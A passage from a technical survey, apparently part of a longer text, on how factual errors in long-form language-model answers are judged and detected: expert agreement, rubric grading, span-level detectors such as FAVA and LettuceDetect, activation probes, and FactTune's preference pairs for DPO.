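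The high factuality scores are weaker evidence than they look. Experts spent 15 to 20 minutes on a question, reading two answers and watching for five kinds of error, so the absence of a mark doesn't confirm that a sentence is true. The low completeness scores are hard to interpret because an omission doesn't belong to any one sentence, and experts could mark a whole answer as incomplete. When the researchers later prepared training data for a feedback model, they copied such a mark to every sentence, so all eight sentences of the mortgage answer were labelled "incomplete". The number of incomplete sentences is therefore a poor measure of how much is missing.

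### How far the experts agreed

Most questions had only one expert. To measure agreement, Sachdeva and colleagues used a subset of about 15% and computed Krippendorff's alpha for the choice of the better answer:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the experts had assigned the same mix of labels at random. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters here because the experts usually chose GPT-4. Two people who each pick GPT-4 81% of the time without reading anything will agree on 69% of questions.

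The last column below converts alpha back into plain agreement, assuming that the subset had the same split of preferences as the whole field:

| Field | Questions | Preferred GPT-4 | Alpha | Rough share of pairs of verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 94 | 67% | 0.01 | 56% |
| Chemistry | 96 | 78% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Biology | 110 | 75% | 0.36 | 76% |
| Economics | 110 | 86% | 0.31 | 83% |
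| History | 92 | 91% | 0.52 | 92% |
| Technology | 110 | 84% | 0.53 | 87% |
| Law | 86 | 84% | 0.59 | 89% |
| Average | | 81% | 0.36 | 79% |

If the subset was spread evenly, each alpha rests on 13 to 17 questions, so the differences between fields could be largely luck.

Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of identifying detailed errors that affect the overall preference, not to a failure of their evaluation. They cite *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), which reached a similar view. Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare 140 pairs of answers, and collected 260 judgements with written reasons. Some pairs contained a Reddit answer and a GPT-3 answer, and the others contained two Reddit answers. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged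 from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. It was 0.50 in physics, which suggests that the value near zero in HaluQuestQA isn't due to the subject itself.

Xu and colleagues argue that experts disagree because they weigh an answer's qualities differently. One puts accuracy first, while another prefers an answer that a beginner can follow, and neither is mistaken. On this view, adding a third or fourth expert would only show which preference is more common. The remedy is to have experts judge accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding separately instead of giving an overall verdict.

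A developer who needs training labels could interpret these agreement rates more harshly. Suppose one answer really is better and each expert, working independently, has the same chance of picking it. Agreement of 79% then means each expert is right about 88% of the time, and the 56% agreement in physics means each is right about 67% of the time. A third of the physics labels would train the model to prefer the worse answer. On this view, the remedy is to ask more experts about each question. A majority vote of three would raise the accuracy of the physics labels to about 75%, at three times the cost.

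The written reasons show people valuing different things, but some of the labels look like mistakes. One expert marked the question "How is GPS free?" as a misconception, partly because people outside the United States often have to pay for internet service before they can use GPS. But a GPS receiver needs no internet connection, as the Reddit answer on the same screen explained. One of the expert's two sources was a page on Quora, where anyone can post an answer. Measuring agreement on individual errors would help separate differences of taste from mistakes, but the reported alphas cover only the overall preference.

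In most of the fields, the labels are accurate enough to train on if there are enough of them. If 88% are right, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about seven to one, and preference training can learn from data like that. HaluQuestQA is small, though, and Sachdeva and colleagues got mixed results when they ran DPO on its preferences, as a later section describes.

Overall preferences can favour longer answers, which is the bigger problem for factual accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' data, picking the longer answer matched the expert's choice 68% of the time, while a second expert matched it about 80% of the time. The factual errors that experts mark are the better training signal, although nobody has shown how consistently experts mark them.

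### What expertise adds

Early studies of long-form answers relied on annotators without expert knowledge. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) used mostly computer science graduate students, who spent about two minutes on each pair of answers. The annotators were often unfamiliar with the topics and said that experts would judge correctness better.

Xu and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' written reasons for preferring an answer with 50 from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had judged answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their reasons and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for the experts and 6 times for the crowdworkers, who cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific. The two groups judged different questions, so the gap may not be due to expertise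 alone. In one case, an expert preferred an answer that gave two causes of baldness to an answer that gave one, and added that both had missed genetics. The crowdworkers had only a few retrieved articles, which may not reveal that a cause is missing.

For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked experts to judge every statement in an answer, which HaluQuestQA and Xu and colleagues' study did not require. They recruited 484 people in 32 fields, each with formal education and at least three years' work in the field. The experts wrote questions from their professional lives, such as how to treat a particular stage of oesophageal cancer, and then judged answers from GPT-4 and Bing Chat systems. They rated each sentence on a five-point scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", judged its source, and corrected the sentence where necessary. The resulting dataset contains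 2,177 questions with checked and revised answers.

The experts called just over half of the sentences definitely correct. When "probably correct" is included, the share rises above 85% in many fields. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious because it is hard to be sure of a fact in a short time. A preference label or an unmarked sentence does not show that uncertainty. Only one expert judged each answer, so there is no figure for agreement between experts. The researchers checked 120 answers in engineering and medicine, where some of them had expertise, and for most kinds of label they agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time.

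Automatic checking reproduced the experts' verdicts well for correct sentences but poorly for incorrect ones. The test used the FActScore procedure with Google Search as its source and GPT-3.5 as the verifier. Agreement was measured separately for each label with F1, which combines the share of sentences given a label that the experts also gave it with the share of sentences the experts gave that label that the verifier found. F1 was 0.92 for correct sentences and 0.12 for incorrect ones, mostly because the verifier missed the incorrect ones. An average over all sentences hides this weakness, because most sentences are correct. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a current verifier would probably do better.

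Experts also accepted citations that a program rejected. One answer advised adding baking soda or calcium carbonate to raise the pH of water. The cited passage said that alkalis raise the pH of a swimming pool, and gave baking soda as an example. The expert accepted the citation, knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali, but the program rejected it. The program accepted only 38% of the citations that experts considered complete, though training it on part of the experts' data raised this to 91%.

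Experts can also judge whether a source is reliable. About half of the medical sentences cited a source that the expert did not consider reliable, and one answer about breast cancer relied on a blog comment.

### Criteria written in advance

An expert can write down what a good answer should contain and leave the marking to someone else or to a program. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, physicians write criteria for each conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), and a grader decides whether the answer meets it. In an invented example, a rubric for a question about sudden weakness in one arm might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. An answer that leaves out the ambulance would then score lower even if none of its sentences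 was wrong.

A rubric can also be reused to grade new answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The rubrics had a median of 12 criteria per summary. Of the 41,180 criteria, about 70% described content that the answer should include and 30% described content that it should avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries one criterion at a time.

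This again raises the question of whether the grader is right. HealthBench includes 60,896 grades by physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. On a sample of these grades, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, which is the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met". Part of the shortfall may come from the physicians, because a grader can't match two physicians who disagree about the same answer. But GPT-4.1 is far from perfect on these shared criteria, and the grades don't test it on criteria written for a single conversation, which made up 85% of the criteria for the summaries.

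Rubrics penalise only the errors that their writers expected, so an answer can invent a drug interaction and lose nothing unless a criterion covers it. Claim-by-claim checking can catch that kind of error, so it complements rubrics. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that raters interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression, which would bring back the disagreement over overall preferences.

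Lawyers have gone furthest in separating claims that can be looked up from claims that need judgement. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, has one category for whether an answer states the law correctly and another for whether it applies that law correctly to the facts of the case. Statutes and rulings can settle the first, but the second needs legal judgement. *PLawBench* (2026), which 39 Chinese legal experts helped to build, notes that legal reasoning often has no single correct answer, and therefore puts more weight on sound analysis than on having several people label the same item. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Instead of rating a model's reasoning as a whole, seven Korean lawyers, in two groups that could not confer, recorded whether it covered each of 300 legal issues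 and reached the right conclusion.

*LFQA-E* (2024) also narrows the task, by having annotators with a background or coursework in the subject check answers for the key information in a reference text. A correct answer that differs from the reference may therefore lose the comparison. Annotators could start only after reaching 90% consistency on 35 examples that the researchers had already labelled. This makes the labels more uniform, but it also trains annotators to share the researchers' view.

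### Time and cost

| Work | Task | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* | Non-experts compare two answers | 2 minutes | |
| *LFQA-E* | Make 4 to 6 comparisons against a reference | | $2 per question |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Judge and correct one answer | 14 minutes | $15 per hour, about $3.50 per answer |
| Xu and colleagues | Compare two answers and explain the choice | 15 to 30 minutes | $3.25 per question |
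| Sachdeva and colleagues | Mark errors in two answers and choose one | 15 to 20 minutes | £3,000 in all, about £4.30 per question |

Writing good criteria costs far more. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts worked in turn on the reference answer and rubric for each question. Each earned $44 to $74 per question, or roughly $130 to $220 for all three.

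The cost of expert judgement depends on how often a developer needs a score. If experts worked through Tian and colleagues' 2,960 biographies at the ExpertQA rate, they would need about 680 hours and earn about $10,000, which a laboratory could afford once. No panel of experts could score answers fast enough for online reinforcement learning. A program can use a $200 rubric to score thousands of answers to the same question, provided that it applies the criteria as the experts meant them.

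## Detectors that locate errors inside an answer

An expert who marks the words "Inigo Jones" in the reply about the Great Fire gives a developer more useful information than a score of four out of six does. A detector does this marking automatically. It takes an answer, usually with the question and sometimes with retrieved documents, and assigns each part of the answer a label or a probability of error. Some detectors also name the type of error or propose a correction.

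### Words, phrases, sentences and claims

The amount of text each label covers limits what a developer can do with it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the probability of each one. If a detector labels tokens or phrases, it can mark only "Inigo Jones", so that training discourages just the name and an editor can replace it with Wren's. If the detector labels the whole sentence, training also discourages the true information that a new cathedral replaced the old one. Mask-DPO and the feedback model trained on HaluQuestQA, which later sections cover, both use sentence labels.

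Some errors span more than a phrase. In the sentence that credits the fire with ending the plague, both events are real and only the connection between them is doubtful, so it is more natural to label the whole sentence. Claims are the easiest unit to check against evidence, but an extractor has reworded them, so a verdict on a claim can be applied to particular tokens only after the claim is traced back to the words it came from.

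Errors that people mark by hand usually cover several tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 marked errors in RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 texts that models wrote from supplied documents. The median error is 5 tokens long, and about a tenth are a single token. A token that follows an erroneous one is also part of an error 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a token that follows a correct one. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) use this pattern in *CORTEX*. They score each token by how strongly the retrieved documents influence it, then smooth the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label.

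### Precision, recall and base rates

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are right. This is different from factual precision, which describes an answer. Its recall is the share of the errors that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of correct text that it flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

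For a sentence detector, $TP$ is the number of wrong sentences it flags, $FP$ the number of correct sentences it flags, $FN$ the number of wrong sentences it misses, and $TN$ the number of correct sentences it does not flag.

Precision depends on how common errors are. Take a detector that catches 80% of wrong sentences and flags 10% of correct ones, and give it 1,000 sentences of which 100 are wrong. It flags 80 wrong sentences and 90 correct ones, so it is right in 80 of 170 flags, or 47%. The same detector does much better or worse on other texts:

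| Wrong sentences per 1,000 | Wrong ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

If training penalises every flagged sentence, then at an error rate of 10% more than half of the penalties fall on correct sentences, and the policy learns to leave out true details. The problem grows as training succeeds, because a larger share of the flagged sentences are correct when the policy makes fewer errors.

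The flags are still useful. Only 20 of the 830 unflagged sentences are wrong, so deleting everything flagged would raise the share of correct sentences from 90% to 97.6%, but it would also remove a tenth of the correct ones. Flags can also help rank whole answers. Replacing a correct sentence with a wrong one adds 0.7 flags on average, so the answer with fewer flags is more likely to be the better one.

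A stricter threshold is another option. At a 10% error rate, a detector that caught only half of the errors but flagged 2% of correct sentences would have a precision of 74%. Training would penalise fewer true statements, but it would treat more false ones as correct.

### FAVA and its six error types

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, introduced FAVA, a detector that compares an answer with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. It writes the answer out again with each error marked, and corrects the errors that a small change can fix. It distinguishes six types, illustrated here with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi:

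| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | He was born on 12 June 1987 (it was 24 June) | Replace the phrase |
| Relation | He acquired the club PSG (it acquired him) | Replace the phrase |
| Contradictory sentence | He was never captain of Argentina | Remove |
| Invented | He is famous for his "airplane kick" | Remove |
| Subjective | He is the best player in the world | Remove |
| Unverifiable | He likes singing to his family | Remove |

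The list covers more than factual errors. It also includes subjective statements, which are opinions, and unverifiable statements, which may be true. A developer who trained against all six types would discourage opinions and hard-to-verify truths along with mistakes.

To test detectors, 20 students marked errors in the answers that ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models gave to 200 requests. Of the roughly 1,000 annotated answers, 902 serve as test data. Two students marked each answer, and Mishra and colleagues report 75% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60% on its exact type. Between 60% and 70% of each model's answers had at least one error. The mix of error types is uncertain because entity errors make up 48% of the total in the main text but 28% in an appendix table.

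There were too few human labels to train on, so the researchers generated training examples with deliberate errors. ChatGPT rewrote Wikipedia passages in various styles, such as a blog post or a speech. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors one type at a time and marked each error. A program removed the marks to create the training input, and the version with the errors marked and corrected was the target output. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 35,074 such examples, which cost about $3,000 to generate.

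This method gives exact labels because the program has the location of each error. But the errors may not resemble those that models make unprompted. For example, one inserted error changes the name of a games console from "3DO Interactive Multiplayer" to "Interactive Singleplayer". People rated how realistic and varied the errors were in 50 examples, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.36.

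FAVA was still much better than a prompted ChatGPT at finding the faulty sentences in ChatGPT's answers:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without documents | 35% | 87% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved documents | 50% | 93% |
| FAVA | 69% | 90% |

FAVA had a precision of 80% and a recall of 81% on answers by the larger Llama 2 model. Identifying the type of error was harder, with an average F1 of about 0.48 across the six types. FAVA did poorly on invented entities in ChatGPT's answers, since five passages can rarely show that an entity doesn't exist. Some of the published figures conflict. For entity errors in ChatGPT's answers, the reported F1 is 0.55, but the reported precision and recall imply 0.43.

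In a stricter check, people judged each mark in 50 of FAVA's outputs and found 56% correct, against 24% for ChatGPT with documents. False alarms also reduced accuracy when the researchers applied the corrections. FAVA's edits raised the FActScore of ChatGPT's biographies from 66.7 to 70.0, while edits by ChatGPT without documents lowered it to 58.6. All of these models date from 2023, so FAVA's lead over prompted models may not hold today.

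### Token-level verifiers for retrieval-based answers

When a system writes its answer from retrieved documents, a detector can check the answer against them. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trains a small model on RAGTruth to do this. The model takes the documents, the question and the answer as input, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a marked phrase. In one RAGTruth example, an answer about statistics describes the third quartile as splitting off the highest 75% of the data. The source gives the lowest 75% or the highest 25%, so the correct mark covers just "highest 75%".

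The larger version has 396 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a chat model, and can check 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. The table compares it with a prompted GPT-4 Turbo on question answering, first at deciding whether an answer contains any error and then at marking the right characters:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, whole answers | 66% | 75% |
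| GPT-4 Turbo, whole answers | 33% | 91% |
| LettuceDetect, marked text | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, marked text | 24% | 52% |

Results vary by task even within RAGTruth. On summaries, LettuceDetect found only 35% of the marked text. It also measures faithfulness to the source documents, so it does not flag false statements that an answer repeats from them.

Long documents cause another failure, because small verifiers can process only a limited amount of text. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, with artificial errors in half of the answers. In 95% of cases, some of the evidence fell outside the range of a verifier limited to 8,000 tokens, and its recall was 6%. Their own verifier, which processes up to 32,000 tokens, had a recall of 55%. Its F1 of 0.50 implies that about 46% of its flags were right. On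 the short documents in RAGTruth, it was less accurate than LettuceDetect, with a token-level F1 of 0.53 against 0.62.

The same researchers found that two common training choices produce false alarms. One is giving errors extra weight in the loss because they are rare. The other is adding training data in which nearly every answer contains an error. In the sets they tried, 89% to 100% of the answers contained an error, compared with 43% in RAGTruth, and the detector learned to predict errors everywhere. Synthetic sets like FAVA's, with about three errors in most passages, carry the same risk.

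### How ANAH-v2 grew its sentence labels

Another way to get enough training data is to have a detector label real answers, train a better detector on those labels, and repeat. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) did this for whole sentences. It started with about 12,000 labelled sentences in English and Chinese from *ANAH* (2024). GPT-4 had drafted those labels and people had corrected them.

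For each sentence, the detector receives the question and a reference document. It decides whether the sentence states any fact, copies out the relevant parts of the document, and then judges whether they support the sentence, contradict it or leave it unverifiable. In the second stage, the researchers collected answers to the same questions from 13 more models and had the first detector label them. In the third stage, they added new topics and used the second detector.

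| Stage | Topics | Answers | Sentences | Accuracy of the resulting detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2,798 | 12,188 | 84.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 46,006 | 209,241 | 88.2% |
| 3 | 3,172 | 196,930 | 822,520 | 89.6% |

GPT-4 scored 87.0% on the same test, a held-out part of the original data. To reduce random mistakes, the detector labelled each sentence several times and kept the most common label. Without this voting in either labelling or testing, the final accuracy was 86.7%. Improving the detector between stages also helped, since the final accuracy was 86.4% when the first detector labelled all the new data.

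No human corrected the new labels. If the detectors were as accurate on new sentences as on the test set, roughly 100,000 of the 822,520 labels are wrong. Gu and colleagues noticed that people tended to leave GPT-4's drafts unchanged, so some of the test labels may be wrong too.

The detector also worked well on two other datasets without further training. It was 82% accurate on the English HaluEval and 94% on the Chinese HalluQA, while GPT-4 scored 65% and 63%. But the first-stage detector had already reached 80% and 92%, so using 67 times as many labels added only 1.7 points on HaluEval and 2.7 on HalluQA, compared with 4.7 on the original test.

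Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Gu and colleagues used the detector to measure other models and found errors in 5.3% of sentences when Qwen1.5-14B answered with a reference document. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of correct sentences would report about the same figure for answers with no errors. False alarms affect rankings less. Using the detector to choose the best of 36 answers by InternLM2-7B raised a separate measure of agreement with the correct answer or document from 25% to 37%.

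### Asking the model itself

A detector can also work without documents, though it can then miss false claims that the model has learned as fact.

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave to its own words. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, tested it on Llama 3 8B's answers to LongFact prompts. They used Google Search to label the claims, then compared 223 false claims with 223 true ones. Averaging the probabilities, looking only at the least likely tokens, and looking only at names and other entities all failed to separate the two groups reliably. A low probability can mean that the model is unsure of the fact or that it could have worded the fact in many ways.

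They then compared methods that ask the model about each claim or train it to judge. Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. Guessing scores 50%. The last column shows detectors trained on LongFact and tested on biographies:

| Method | LongFact | Biographies | LongFact to biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability that the claim is true | 53.4% | 56.3% | |
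| Compare with 20 resampled answers | 69.1% | 71.9% | |
| Ask "true or false" | 69.9% | 72.3% | |
| Ask for reasoning, then "true or false" | 74.9% | 74.8% | |
| Train a probe | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tune to answer "true" or "false" | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% | 80.9% | |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. In this study, the probe did worse on the new domain than asking a model "true or false", which needs no training.

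RATE-FT, the researchers' own method, extends ordinary fine-tuning by adding an explanation based on search results after each "true" or "false" in the training data, and by also training the model to answer a question about the same fact. For the false claim that Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist, the training data might contain "false", a note that he is a cellist, and the question of which instrument he plays, with the correct answer. After training, the detector no longer needs a search engine, and it only has to generate "true" or "false", so the explanations add no computation when it is used.

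The extra questions and the rationales both help. On LongFact, the score is 77.5% without the extra questions and 77.9% without the rationales. Adding paraphrased claims instead, to match the amount of training data, gives only 76.8%. The main gap in the evidence is whether RATE-FT transfers to new domains, because Qin and colleagues left it out of their new-domain test.

Balanced accuracy also makes a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In the pilot data, 223 of 2,617 claims were false before the researchers balanced true and false claims. If RATE-FT classified 79.6% of true claims and 79.6% of false ones correctly, about 27% of the claims it flagged in that unbalanced data would be false. The researchers suggest sending uncertain claims to a search engine, which would limit the harm from wrong flags but give up some of the savings.

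### Probes that flag errors as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on far more data and on a narrower target: invented or wrong names, dates, citations and similar details. These occupy definite tokens, so a probe can flag them while the model is still writing. For token $i$ with activations $\mathbf{h}_i$, the simplest probe computes

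$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. This takes almost no extra computation.

Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the labels by searching the web for each entity, at about $0.70 per answer. It could mark an entity as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle, and the researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. A label covers the whole phrase even if only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the final digits. The training loss therefore has two parts:

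$$(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and phrase $s$, and $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 elsewhere. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first and later only from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

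A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the language model's weights. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The baseline, semantic entropy, samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Detector | AUC, LongFact | Recall, LongFact | AUC, HealthBench | Recall, HealthBench |
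|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The recall figures assume a threshold that flags 10% of correct entities. If one entity in ten were wrong, only about 45% of the best probe's flags on LongFact would be correct. Token probabilities did better here than in Qin and colleagues' test, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact, but still did much worse than the probes.

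Transfer looks better than in Qin and colleagues' study. The probes did as well on HealthBench's medical questions as on LongFact, although medicine was not entirely new to them because the training prompts also covered it. They also separated right from wrong solutions to maths problems, with an AUC of about 0.87. A probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on another model's answers. But on long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

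The labels limit how far these figures can be trusted. In a test with errors inserted into Wikipedia text, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Scoring against these labels penalizes a probe for correctly leaving alone an entity that Claude wrongly flagged, and rewards a probe that has learned to copy Claude's mistakes. The method also focuses on entities, so it doesn't target false claims about how they are related, such as a claim that a real person was a member of a real academy when they weren't, though Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases.

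LoRA adapters can change the model they monitor. When Llama 3.1 8B was adapted without a penalty for changing its output, its answers won only 36% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding the penalty raised this to 53%, with almost no loss of detection.

Obeso and colleagues also made models stop and decline to answer when the detector scored a token above a threshold. On short factual questions, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 28% to 50%. But the share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to 10%.

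## Building preference pairs from factuality scores

The simplest way to turn factuality scores into training data for DPO is to prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pair. Tian and colleagues did this for biographies with a method they named FactTune. Later methods mostly use the same approach but change the score or how pairs are chosen.

### FactTune's pairs

Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give $296 \times 45 = 13{,}320$ pairs, minus any ties. A second training set covers 150 medical conditions, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question. That makes 900 questions with 15 pairs each, or up to 13,500 pairs.

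Llama-1-7B, a small open model from 2023, generated all the answers at a temperature of 1.0, so it sampled each token with exactly the probability it had computed. Before running DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the policy to imitate all of these answers, accurate or not. This model, before DPO, is the baseline in the results below.

Using every pair produces a lot of training data from a few answers, but the pairs are not independent. A scoring mistake on one biography can affect all nine pairs that contain it. The labels used in DPO also ignore the size of the score difference, so a pair of biographies scoring 0.95 and 0.40 gets the same label as a pair scoring 0.75 and 0.74.

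### Wikipedia support and model confidence

FactTune comes in two versions. The first scores each answer with FActScore's procedure, so an answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The second needs no documents and relies on a model's confidence:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims and turns each one into a question.
2. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times.
3. A program groups the answers that use the same words, ignoring words such as "the".
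4. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the answer's score.

A claim can get a low score only because its question is ambiguous. If the claim is that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, the question should be "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The shorter "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw "cello" half of the time and "basketball" the other half.

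Suppose Llama-1-7B is asked for Ma's year of birth 20 times and answers 1955 fourteen times and 1953 six times. The score is the share of the most common answer, 14/20 or 0.70, whether the biography gave the year as 1955, 1953 or 1951. It therefore measures how consistently the model answers the question. Training on it encourages the model to write about things it answers consistently, but does not directly penalize a wrong year.

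Tian and colleagues make this reasoning explicit in the 2024 conference version of the study and add a variant called expected confidence. In the same example, expected confidence is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If the model is well calibrated, this is the chance that one newly sampled answer is correct, because the model answers 1955 with probability 0.7 and that answer is right with probability 0.7, and likewise for 1953 with 0.3. The two variants performed about equally well.

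In a comparison that used 12 answers per question instead of 20, grouping them by simple word matching worked better than having GPT-3.5 decide which ones meant the same. The tuned models' biographies were 84% correct with word matching and 79% correct with GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs in a consistent direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. DPO uses only the ranking of the scores, and a consistent error leaves most of that ranking intact because it changes every score in a similar way.

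### What FactTune changed

The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts that FActScore counted per answer for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-Chat is the same model after Meta's preference training for general helpfulness.

| | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
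| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia score | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, confidence score | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |

On biographies, the two versions of FactTune made almost the same number of errors. With the Wikipedia score, the model made about three fewer errors per biography and stated about five more correct facts. With the confidence score, it also made three fewer errors, but it stated almost one fewer correct fact, so its biographies had four fewer claims. This difference is less visible in the shares of claims that were correct, which were 89.5% and 84.6% respectively.

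The conference version used slightly different data, with 288 people for training and 125 for testing. Training with the Wikipedia score worked about as well as before, raising correct facts per biography from 13.47 to 19.32 and cutting errors from 6.49 to 2.76. The confidence score gave weaker results, with 11.74 correct facts and 3.51 errors. Its share of correct facts was 78.3%, barely above the 77.4% of Llama-2-Chat, which gave 21.41 correct facts. The evidence for the Wikipedia score is therefore much firmer than for the confidence score.

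FactTune also helped a model that had already had general preference training, though by less. With the Wikipedia score, Llama-2-Chat's biographies went from 77.4% to 82.1% correct. Since most people use chat models, this smaller gain is probably closer to what FactTune would achieve in practice.

Sample biographies of the film-maker Greta Gerwig show that the tuned models still made factual errors. The biography from the baseline, a version of Llama-1-7B, wrongly included attendance at the San Francisco Art Institute and a nomination for a Tony, a theatre award, for directing the film *Lady Bird*. After tuning with the Wikipedia score, the biography had neither error and included her year of birth, 1983, but it listed an Oscar nomination for best actress in *Lady Bird*, in which she didn't act. The model tuned on confidence dated the film to 2012, five years too early.

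The style also changed. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia version's biographies more fluent than the baseline's in only 33% of comparisons, compared with 75% for the confidence version's.

### The human check

Because FActScore both supplied the training labels for the Wikipedia version and measured the results, Tian and colleagues also hired people through Prolific to count the facts and the errors in answers by the baseline and the tuned Llama-1-7B:

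| | Baseline | After FactTune | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical, people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

Human checkers found large gains on both tasks, so the improvement is real, but on medical questions their gain was about a third smaller than the gain measured by FActScore. The sample of only 25 answers per model is better suited to confirming a large gain than to measuring it exactly. Their counts can be used to detect a policy that fools the claim extractor or the verifier. But because the checkers worked from a Wikipedia article assigned by the researchers, the counts can't be used to detect a policy that repeats Wikipedia's mistakes or avoids true facts that Wikipedia leaves out.

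### Asking the model to grade its own claims

Two later methods try to do without Wikipedia, as FactTune's confidence version does. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the resampling with a direct question. The model receives a question about one fact and the answer from its own biography, and must choose between "True" and "False". The claim's score is the probability the model gives to "True". Unlike FactTune's confidence score, this one depends on the answer in the biography, so if the model gives 1955 a higher probability, a biography that says 1951 should score lower.

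The researchers sampled 30 biographies for each of 50 people and ranked each person's biographies by average score. For Llama-2-7B, they paired every biography in the top half with every one in the bottom half, which gives up to $15 \times 15 = 225$ pairs per person.

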